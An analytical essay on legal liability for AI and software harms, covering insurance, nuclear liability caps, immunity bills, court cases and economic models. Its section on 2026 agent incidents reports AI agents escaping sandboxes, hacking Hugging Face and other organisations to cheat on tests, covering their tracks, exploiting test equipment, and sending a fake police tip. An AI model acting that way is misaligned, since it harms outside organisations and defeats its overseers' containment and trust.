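The case for strict liability also assumes that firms can buy insurance, but some insurers have moved toward excluding AI. Late in 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Berkley's wording would exclude claims involving almost any use of AI, including AI in products the client sells. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard forms that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

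An insurer can cope with many accidents as long as they are independent. Suppose it covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects ten claims and will very rarely see more than twenty, so premiums of a little over $10 million and a modest reserve are enough. Now suppose that all 1,000 hospitals run the same program, and that there is a 1% chance of a bad update injuring a patient in every one of them. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other it needs $1 billion immediately. Keeping that much money available is expensive, and premiums have to cover it.

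Software produces this second kind of loss because every customer runs the same code, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. Calder's ten comas a year are the first kind, and an insurer could price them easily. The smell accident is the worst case because it strikes many hospitals at once and no past claims show how likely it was. The insurer also has to guess which rule a court will apply. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) lists four that matter to insurers, from negligence to an employer's liability for its employees.

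Losing insurance would mean losing more than compensation. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how, when the market works well, insurers offer cheaper cover to firms that take precautions, the precautions become standard practice, and more firms adopt the technology.

Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect these fears to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Many existing policies already cover AI without mentioning it. Sharkey and Abraham also predict a market in policies written specifically for AI, and note that cyber insurance, now a $16.5 billion business in the United States, began the same way. A few AI policies already exist. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London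 began covering losses from faulty chatbots in 2025.

The exclusions may even help that market, since an insurer that excludes AI from its general policies has a reason to sell AI coverage separately. But cyber insurance has not solved the problem of simultaneous losses. Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10 to 20% of the largest companies' losses from the CrowdStrike outage. Sharkey and Abraham's prediction is therefore more convincing for scattered injuries than for a failure in every hospital on the same night.

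### The nuclear bargain

In the 1950s, private companies would not build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not sell enough cover. Congress therefore limited the industry's liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and in 2024 it extended the Act for another 40 years.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of each large reactor must now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all operators must contribute up to about $160 million for each of their reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation. Payment goes through the operator, so injured people don't have to work out which supplier made a faulty part. After a serious release of radiation, operators cannot defend themselves by arguing that they were careful.

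Under the Price-Anderson Act, victims of a nuclear accident give up claims above the limit in return for guaranteed funds and not having to prove fault. Each reactor operator also has a financial interest in the safety of the others' reactors. A similar scheme might suit the developers of the most advanced AI models, who are few and watch each other closely.

The main objection to a cap is that it weakens the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. Suppose a developer could spend $200 million on a safeguard that would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. The safeguard would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so a careful firm should buy it. With liability capped at $16 billion, it would save the developer only $8 million in expected liability. Bankruptcy already limits what a firm pays, so the cap would change little for a firm worth $5 billion. It would matter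 much more for the biggest AI companies, which could pay far more than $16 billion. Weil's proposal to charge developers for disasters they merely risked addresses the opposite problem from Price-Anderson.

Accidents at American commercial reactors have never come near the liability limit. Three Mile Island, the worst of them, cost insurers about $71 million. The Japanese government estimates the cost of the Fukushima disaster at well over $100 billion, and an American accident on that scale would leave most of the victims' losses unpaid unless Congress stepped in.

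Nuclear power also had a regulator that licensed every reactor, and everybody knew that the danger was radiation. A cap without licensing would reward firms that had shown nobody their safety work, and Congress would have little basis for setting the amount if people did not agree on the danger. Calder's smell accident is a poor candidate for such a scheme because nobody would have thought to include it.

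### Immunity in return for openness

Legislatures can also exempt firms from some claims. The best-known American example is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of something another person provided. Somebody defamed in a post generally has to sue the person who wrote it. The law is still in force, but it probably gives AI developers little protection. A chatbot's words come from the developer's own system, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have both said they do not think it covers generative AI. Section 230 has no bearing on Calder, because Calder's patients are not complaining about anything it published.

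Newer proposals attach conditions to immunity. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes immunity as a "carrot" that governments could offer in exchange for independent audits and disclosure. The best reason for the exchange is Ramakrishnan's worry that fear of lawsuits discourages firms from investigating dangers, since a firm with immunity could publish what it found.

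Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a bill introduced in June 2025, would protect an AI developer from civil claims over errors its product makes while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish and keep up to date both a description of how it trained and tested the model and the instructions that govern the model's behaviour. The protection would not cover recklessness or fraud, and the professional would remain liable for using the tool badly.

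Under a bill like that, a program that recommends a dose for a doctor to approve would have a good claim to protection, on the reasoning that a trained person can catch the software's mistakes before they reach the patient. Calder's program would have a weak claim, because it sends the rate to the pump itself. The reasoning is plausible for a tenfold overdose, but it fails in the smell accident, because no doctor could have caught a danger unknown to medicine. The developer would be immune and the doctor would have done nothing wrong, so the patients would have nobody to sue.

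Congress does not appear to have voted on the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Other federal proposals would limit liability less than their critics or supporters might expect. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), its three-year override would apply to state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would leave in place state laws of general application, which include tort law, so Calder's patients could still sue.

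Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would mostly widen liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that developers would be liable for financial and reputational harm as well as injuries. The bill would make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, and would end Section 230 two years after becoming law. Neither draft had been formally introduced when these two accounts were written.

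### Tort law as a gap-filler

Medical devices already have a safe harbour that could matter to Calder. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that patients cannot use state tort law to impose safety requirements beyond the FDA's on a device that has passed premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review. The maker of such a device has met a standard set by experts, and a jury that sees only the injured patient should not overrule them. In 1996 the Court had refused similar protection to devices cleared because they resemble one already on the market. Glucommander, the real insulin program, took that easier route, and if Calder did the same, its patients could still sue.

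The distinction makes sense if tort law is meant to fill gaps in regulation. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue for roughly that role in the case of the most advanced AI. Regulators can act before anyone is hurt, and they can restrain firms that could never pay for a disaster. But they have to know what to require, and for new technology they often do not. Tort law already applies to harms that legislatures have not anticipated. On this view, a safe harbour is only as justified as the regulation behind it. A firm that has passed a thorough test for one danger has a fair claim to protection against lawsuits over that danger, but not over others.

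This gives sensible results for anticipated harm. If the FDA required makers of dosing software to test what happens when a pump reconnects, and Calder passed, it could reasonably ask for some protection after the transfer accident. But no regulator had a test for what tiny pulses do to the sense of smell. A cap or immunity that covered unanticipated harm would limit or remove tort liability for harms that regulation is certain to miss. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence liability for these harms, but that would not cover a danger that neither the regulator nor a careful firm could have found.

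## How unforeseeable the harms of software have been

In the cases that have reached a court or a public inquiry, software has rarely caused harm as surprising as the smell accident. The firm could nearly always have named the kind of harm in advance, and the two sides disputed other questions, such as whether the software had caused the injury or whether the firm had ignored earlier reports.

These cases are a biased sample, though. Lawyers who earn a share of the damages turn away people whose injuries nobody could have foreseen, and doctors may never connect an injury as odd as a lost sense of smell with a computer program. Warning signs are also easier to spot in hindsight. So the cases can show that most disputes are not about unforeseeable harm, but they can't show that such harm never happens.

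### A radiation machine, a Camry and the Post Office

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a cancer treatment machine made by the government-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. The worst were about a hundred times the intended dose, and at least three of the patients died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). In Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays, noticed the mistake and corrected it within seconds. The screen showed the right settings, but the machine had not applied the correction, and the patient was hit by a dangerously strong beam.

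An overdose is the most obvious danger of a radiation machine, but nobody at AECL had pictured a fast typist causing one. The Texas accident therefore looks like Calder's transfer accident, in which a foreseen kind of harm happened in an unforeseen way. But AECL had hardly looked for software faults. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion without explaining the figure. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same programming error but hurt nobody, because it had separate hardware circuits to shut off the beam, and AECL left those circuits out of the new machine.

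By the time of the Texas deaths, AECL also had reports of three earlier injuries. After the first, in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an unspread beam, and AECL's engineers told him it could not. After another, in Washington State, the company wrote that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the damage. Such an accident was hard to predict at first, but in less than a year the company had reason to expect one. AECL settled the resulting lawsuits, so no court ruled on its conduct.

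*Bookout v. Toyota* (2013) reached a jury. In 2007 Jean Bookout's Camry sped up as she left an Oklahoma highway and hit an embankment, injuring her badly and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota said she had pressed the wrong pedal. NASA engineers had examined Toyota's electronic throttles for the US road safety regulator and reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that explained drivers' complaints, though they could not prove that none existed. Bookout's expert, Michael Barr, studied the source code for longer. He testified that if one part of the program stopped running, the throttle could stay open and the safety checks might not detect it.

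Barr could not show that this had happened in Bookout's car, since such a failure would leave no trace. The jury still found against Toyota, awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family, and decided that the company had acted with reckless disregard. The two sides settled before the jury could set punitive damages. In 2014 Toyota paid $1.2 billion to resolve a federal criminal investigation, but that concerned misleading statements about floor mats and sticking pedals, not software.

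Every carmaker knows that a throttle stuck open can kill, so the dispute between Bookout and Toyota was about proof. Making Toyota liable for unforeseeable harm would not have helped Bookout. She needed to win without identifying the exact fault, and the jury in effect allowed that.

Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, caused harm because people trusted it. From 1999 it showed shortfalls in the accounts of the self-employed subpostmasters who ran local branches. The Post Office made them repay the money and prosecuted hundreds for theft or false accounting. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, called the helpline 91 times about a shortfall that reached about £26,000. He lost in court in 2007, and the judge also ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

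In 2019 the High Court held, in a case brought by 555 subpostmasters, that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so. Mr Justice Fraser called the Post Office's denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, of which the claimants kept about £12 million after legal and funding costs. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024, and by mid-2025 the government and the Post Office had paid more than £1 billion in compensation. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. It also found that Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the software could make mistakes.

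As in the keystroke accident, the firm did not deal with a known fault, but this time the harm was on a national scale. Unlike in Calder's case, most of the harm was financial ruin and wrongful conviction, which product liability generally doesn't cover, and the subpostmasters sued the deployer rather than Fujitsu, the developer. Even strict liability for defective software would have done little for Castleton. Ordinary care would also have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, in which the company skipped a staged release.

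### A driver who trusted the car

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, but he testified that he had expected Autopilot to brake for an obstacle.

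Tesla's manual told drivers to pay attention and to use Autopilot on highways without cross traffic. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs argued that Tesla knew drivers would ignore these instructions and still let them switch Autopilot on. They had good evidence, because the US National Transportation Safety Board had recommended in 2017, after a fatal Tesla crash the year before, that carmakers prevent drivers from using such systems in conditions they were not designed for. Tesla replied that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame and that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

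In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one third responsible and McGee, who had already settled, two thirds responsible. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, so Tesla's remaining option was to appeal to the Eleventh Circuit.

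The verdict suggests that jurors do not excuse a firm just because the accident would not have happened without a careless user. Inattention is the main thing a driver-assistance system has to allow for, and a firm can measure this misuse from its own data, as Calder could measure how often nurses fail to notice a wrong rate.

### Feeds and chatbots

The social media cases are more like the smell accident, because the harm took years to become visible. When designers began making endlessly scrolling pages in the mid-2000s, few people would have predicted that teenagers would blame such features for depression. The companies learned more as they grew. An internal Facebook slide from 2019, which *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, read: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image concerns.

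In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury returned the first verdict against the companies in these cases. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old identified as K.G.M., had used YouTube from about the age of six and Instagram from about nine. Her lawyers attacked design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling instead of particular posts, so Section 230 did not block the claim. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading the public about children's safety. The companies said they would appeal. Meta settled claims by states in August 2026.

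Harm to a teenager using social media in 2008 would have been unforeseeable, as it was for the first patients who lost their sense of smell. By the time K.G.M. joined Instagram, around 2015, the harm was foreseeable if the jury was right that the companies already understood the danger. Scientists still disagree about how much social media has contributed to the rise in teenage depression, so disputing causation will probably remain the companies' best defence.

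Warnings that chatbots could cause delusions came long before the products. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that brief use of ELIZA, his simple conversation program of the 1960s, could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in a medical journal whether the new chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. That year the press reported the suicide of a Belgian man who had spent weeks confiding in a chatbot.

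In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product. The case ended in January 2026, when Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families. The terms are private, and no appeal court will review the ruling. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI answered that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

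OpenAI has published much of what a jury would need to know about the risk. On the day the Raines sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which comes to about 1.2 million people a week given the 800 million weekly users it then reported. The figure covers people in distress, not people the software harmed, but it shows that OpenAI could predict such conversations about as well as Calder predicts its insulin error.

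The comparison with the insulin accident fails at the next step, because nobody knows how to fix Calder's error. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of deliberately difficult test conversations about self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Because the tests were so difficult, neither figure describes ordinary use. But an improvement that large within a few months suggests that some of the risk was avoidable, and a plaintiff would ask why OpenAI had not done the work sooner. OpenAI could fairly reply that researchers had to learn what a good answer looks like, and that a chatbot that ends every sad conversation would also fail people.

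Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The states partly avoid the argument over foreseeability by framing much of their case as deception. A state that sues over a misleading safety claim has to show what the company said and that it was untrue or misleading, but doesn't have to show that the company could have predicted a particular death. None of these suits had produced a final judgment against OpenAI by early December 2026.

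### Agents that broke into other organizations

The 2026 break-ins by AI agents are the hardest case, because the firms running the agents did not ask for them and say they did not expect them. OpenAI disclosed in July that a swarm of its agents had escaped a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), about 1,200 agents took part, and they also tried to steal data and cover their tracks.

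In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that in May OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems to share test answers. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had hacked into outside systems four times during cybersecurity exercises, and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked other companies.

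Nobody at OpenAI seems to have predicted that its agents would attack Hugging Face. But OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, and a sandbox is meant to keep a program away from other people's computers. Under the Third Restatement's test, a firm that ran such an exercise with weak containment would be careless because the agents might break into something outside. The victim and the route were surprising, but the harm was of the kind that containment is meant to prevent, so the attack belongs in the same category as the transfer accident.

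The firms' own publications support this reading. In September 2024 OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, its safety report on an earlier model, described a hacking exercise that had been set up wrongly. The model could not reach its target, so it got the answer by using a weakness in the test equipment. OpenAI called the episode benign but wrote that it reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", meaning a tendency to gather access and resources to finish a task. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that researchers had told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape a sealed computer. It escaped, then posted details of its success on public websites without being asked.

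OpenAI could answer that the 2024 model never left the company's own equipment, that Anthropic's model had instructions to escape, and that neither had attacked a stranger. This relies on a narrow description of the harm, which a court that followed *Hughes*, the paraffin lamp case, would probably reject. The general danger was that an agent would leave its test environment in pursuit of a score, and OpenAI had published a mild example of it almost two years earlier.

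Foreseeability is harder to judge when a firm gives an agent an ordinary task rather than a hacking exercise. Before 2026, a firm that asked an agent to collect public statistics might reasonably have thought the main risk was bad data. If the agent had broken into a government database to finish the task, that would have been less expected than a break-in during a hacking exercise. Even so, the firm would have given a program with hacking skills access to the internet, and what it knew about those skills would matter more than what it knew about the task.

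Anthropic disclosed another incident in October 2026, in which its models sent a fake tip to the police during testing. It had written in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 contacted journalists and the police about apparent wrongdoing in some test scenarios. Inventing a crime is different from making an honest mistake about a real one, so whether the earlier behavior made the fake tip foreseeable depends, again, on whether the danger is defined as "false reports" or "contacting outsiders without permission".

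### What the victims could claim

By December 2026 no court appeared to have ruled on any of these break-ins. Hugging Face decided not to sue because, its chief executive Clément Delangue said, it lacked the resources. He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power. *Media Monitor* reports that Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for advanced AI, saw plausible grounds for an ordinary negligence claim that OpenAI should have used a stronger sandbox and monitored the agents more closely.

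Hugging Face would have two advantages that Delta lacked against CrowdStrike. It had no part in the test, so no contract capped its claim, and an intrusion into its own computers is arguably more than a purely financial loss. Other rules fit the case badly because the European directive compensates only individuals, and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities covers only physical harm.

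The employment model fits much better. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI's incidents would produce something like a criminal indictment with a confession attached (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). In civil law, the same substitution makes OpenAI liable without any argument about its sandbox. A human employee who broke into another company to cheat on a work exam would commit a wrong even if it surprised his manager.

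Criminal law doesn't allow that substitution. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorized, and no human at these companies told an agent to break in. Leonard Bailey, who formerly headed the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not be looking at charges under the statute as it stands. Weil warned that agents might do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That is a fair description of criminal law, but it would be too strong for tort law, given Weil's own view of the negligence claim.

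### When a warning makes the next accident foreseeable

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specializing in AI governance, argues that the first organization could say it didn't know its agents were capable of break-ins, but that nobody can say so by the second, third or fourth incident. He suggests that later break-ins are therefore "knowing" and might fall under the criminal statute.

The case for negligence is stronger than the case for a crime. A trucking company doesn't knowingly hit anybody just because it knows that some of its drivers eventually will. Similarly, the hacking statute requires awareness of the facts that made a particular access unauthorized, and general knowledge that agents sometimes misbehave isn't enough. Negligence requires only that a reasonable firm would have seen the risk, and four incidents are more than enough to show that.

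The courts that decided *Feldman* and *Vassallo* expected a company to know what an expert in its field would know. Under that standard, one firm's disclosure is also evidence of what its competitors should have known. After July 2026, any developer testing agents on hacking tasks should have read about the Hugging Face incident, and a small company could not defend itself by saying it had never had an incident of its own.

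Secrecy complicates the question of what was foreseeable. According to *Media Monitor*, OpenAI did not disclose the May incidents until outside researchers found them, and probably had no legal duty to. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports only of "critical safety incidents", such as those that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. So in June, competitors could not have learned from the May break-ins. OpenAI, however, had the evidence on its own systems. If it had noticed by July what its agents had done in May, the Hugging Face attack was a repeat of a known problem. If it hadn't, a court would consider whether a careful firm would have been checking. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face attack, but limited their access and kept the final say over what they published, so a lawsuit might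 reveal more than the disclosures have.

Warnings can also be much vaguer than an incident report. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) imagine a plaintiff's lawyer reading a jury the public warnings of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, then pointing out that they released the technology anyway. They write that no industry has ever documented its foreseeable risks so loudly, and that the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence against themselves.

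A warning makes only the danger it describes foreseeable. A statement that AI could cause human extinction does not help a patient show that her loss of smell was foreseeable, any more than a general remark that medicine is risky would. Otherwise, a single interview about extinction would make a company liable for every harm its software caused. A report that a model escaped its test environment to finish a task is far better evidence in a case about an escape. On this view, Altman's and Amodei's speeches matter less in court than the specific findings in their companies' safety reports.

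A company can also foresee a danger and take reasonable care to prevent it. VandeHei and Allen expect the companies to argue that they spoke about the dangers often and worked to reduce them. That will be a good defense where the work was serious. A firm that published the risk, improved its sandbox and monitored its agents can show a jury that it followed the process negligence law requires. If the firm changed nothing after publishing the risk, the plaintiff can use the publication as evidence that it knew of the danger and failed to act. This difference would matter even more for punitive damages.

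Under American evidence law, if a firm makes repairs after an accident, the injured person generally can't use them to prove that the firm had been careless. No similar rule covers a firm's descriptions of a danger from before the accident. Such a rule would be hard to justify, since it would keep the jury from seeing the best evidence of what the firm knew.

### Proposals in Congress and in Florida

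The Trump administration has said that it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, this describes strict liability, but he and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, were defending existing law, under which liability mostly depends on fault. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers must be. On 9 October the White House's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", but it did not name a penalty.

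Congress's first response to the Hugging Face attack was the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill about shutting systems down. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it within days of the disclosure (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). Three later proposals do deal with liability, and each uses a different standard.

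Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley had earlier proposed holding both the firms that design agents and the people who deploy them to a recklessness standard (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026)). The bill, as 葉 describes it, is stricter on developers. It would amend the hacking statute to make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would be liable only for something closer to recklessness. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy has said that executives might go to prison.

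The developer's standard is essentially negligence, but it settles in advance how broadly to describe the harm. The developer has to foresee that the agent *can hack*, not that it will attack a particular company in a particular way. After the incidents of 2026, almost every leading developer would meet that condition, so a case would depend on the safeguards. But it would be unusual to make such a careless failure a serious crime, and Bailey doubts that changing the hacking statute would help, since such laws are supposed to apply to all technologies alike. The bill would not help Calder's patients, because none of their injuries involved hacking. The senators had introduced the bill by 1 October (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

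Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), and Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This is the closest of the three to what Weil and Ohm want. Ohm urged strict liability at the Senate hearing, although he also praised the common law as flexible enough to handle new situations.

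Trahan's approach would benefit Hugging Face, which could skip the argument over how strong a sandbox ought to be. The approach does not by itself decide who is liable for the smell accident. Taking every care would not have protected the tannery in *Cambridge Water* from liability either, but the tannery won because nobody could have foreseen the type of damage. Legislators writing a strict liability statute have to decide whether to keep that limit, the only point on which the dispute over unforeseeable harm would change the result.

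On 8 September 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier, whose office is suing OpenAI, proposed criminal liability for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. He wants them to face fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring (Law360, *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). According to Nair (2026), *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes*, the proposal builds on the state's rule that anyone who helps or encourages a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it, and would apply to anyone with practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings.

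Liability for helping a crime normally requires intending that the crime happen, which a chatbot's owner seldom does. The proposed liability for companies that fail to fix known loopholes is more workable. It depends on what the company actually knew, so it would cover the keystroke accident but not the other three. It is narrower than ordinary negligence, which also covers loopholes a careful company would have found.

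All three were far from becoming law in early December 2026. The Hawley–Murphy bill, like the RISE Act, will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Trahan released hers as a draft in October. Uthmeier was still working on his with Florida lawmakers, whose next regular session begins in March.

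## What wider liability does to safety and innovation

Supporters of wider liability expect it to make software safer, while opponents expect it to keep useful software off the market. Economists have modelled both effects of liability since the 1970s but have measured them much less often, and mostly in manufacturing and medical devices.

### How much software to run

Negligence and strict liability can make a solvent firm equally careful. Under negligence, the firm takes the precautions a court would require, because doing so frees it from liability. Under strict liability, it takes every precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents, because it would otherwise pay for those accidents. Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that the two rules still lead to different amounts of risky activity. He left out legal costs, insurance and fairness to isolate this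 effect.

In his example, even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence they owe those pedestrians nothing, so they have no reason to consider the risk when deciding whether to drive. Taxi fares don't include the cost of these accidents, so fares stay low and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of the accidents and people take fewer rides.

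In Shavell's model, x is how much care the firm takes, y is how much of the activity it carries on, a(x, y) is the benefit it gets, and l(x) is the expected accident loss per unit of activity. The best outcome for society maximizes a(x, y) − y·l(x). A strictly liable firm pays y·l(x), so it maximizes the same expression. Under negligence, a firm that takes the required care pays none of the losses, so it maximizes a(x, y) alone and expands until one more unit would bring it no benefit.

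Suppose Calder is deciding whether to offer its software to wards for premature babies. The deployment would be worth $60,000 a year after all its other costs, but it would cause accidents costing $80,000 a year despite every reasonable precaution, leaving society $20,000 a year worse off. Under negligence, Calder would go ahead because it wouldn't pay for the accidents, unless a court treated the deployment itself as careless, as Ramakrishnan thinks courts can. Under strict liability, Calder would lose $20,000 a year, so it would stay out. If the accidents cost only $40,000 a year, it would go ahead under either rule.

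This assumes that the wards have no dosing accidents now. Suppose that careful nurses, calculating by hand, cause accidents costing $100,000 a year. The software would then prevent $20,000 of harm a year, on top of its $60,000 in other benefits. But nobody is liable for the mistakes of careful nurses, so preventing them earns Calder nothing. A strictly liable Calder would still compare $60,000 with $80,000 and not deploy the software, leaving the babies in more danger. If hospitals also had to pay for careful nurses' mistakes, the deployment would be worth $160,000 to Calder and the hospitals, which exceeds the $80,000. So Shavell's result supports strict liability for software only if the law treats the alternatives to software in the same way, as enterprise liability would.

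New products often compete with older ones whose risks people already tolerate. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* points out that a new product can be safer than existing ones and still pose new kinds of risk, so a bias in product liability against novel risks would discourage such products.

The rule also matters less when the people at risk are customers who know the danger. Shavell imagines diners who know exactly how likely each restaurant is to poison them. Even if no restaurant is liable, dirty ones lose business and clean ones can charge more. But if diners know only the average risk, a restaurant gains nothing by cleaning its kitchen. Patients are worse off than those diners because they don't choose the dosing software. Hospitals choose it, but they would find it hard to compare the rates of rare errors in competing programs.

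### Whether to look for unknown dangers

A firm can take precautions only against dangers it knows about, so liability for unknown risks works mainly by giving firms a reason to investigate. Shavell also modelled this incentive in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992).

Suppose a trial of the pulsed doses would cost Calder $1 million and have a 10% chance of revealing a flaw that Calder could fix for $0.5 million. Left unfixed, the flaw would do $30 million of harm. If Calder must pay for unknown risks, finding the flaw saves it $29.5 million. The expected value of the trial is 10% of that, or $2.95 million, so Calder runs it.

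If the law excuses Calder for harm it didn't know about, the trial has a slightly negative value for Calder, because it would have to spend $0.5 million on the fix if it found the flaw. Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage firms from investigating is partly about this kind of rule.

A negligence rule can solve the problem by holding Calder to what it should have known. In *Liability for Unknown Risks*, Faure, Visscher and Weber explain that a firm will then do the research worth doing, because skipping it counts as carelessness. If Calder skips the trial, it expects to pay $3 million in damages. If it runs the trial, it expects to pay $1.05 million, including the possible cost of the fix. But a court has to decide years later whether the trial was worth running, and for that it needs the 10% figure, which perhaps only Calder could have estimated. Under strict liability, the court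 doesn't need that figure.

If the chance of finding the flaw were only 2%, the trial would be worth $590,000 and no sensible firm would pay $1 million for it. Strict liability would then determine who pays for the harm but would not lead the firm to run the trial. That seems to support the development risk defence, at least for dangers that are too expensive to discover. Faure and colleagues similarly would accept the defence only where the cost of further research outweighs its expected benefit, a stricter test than one based on what scientists already knew.

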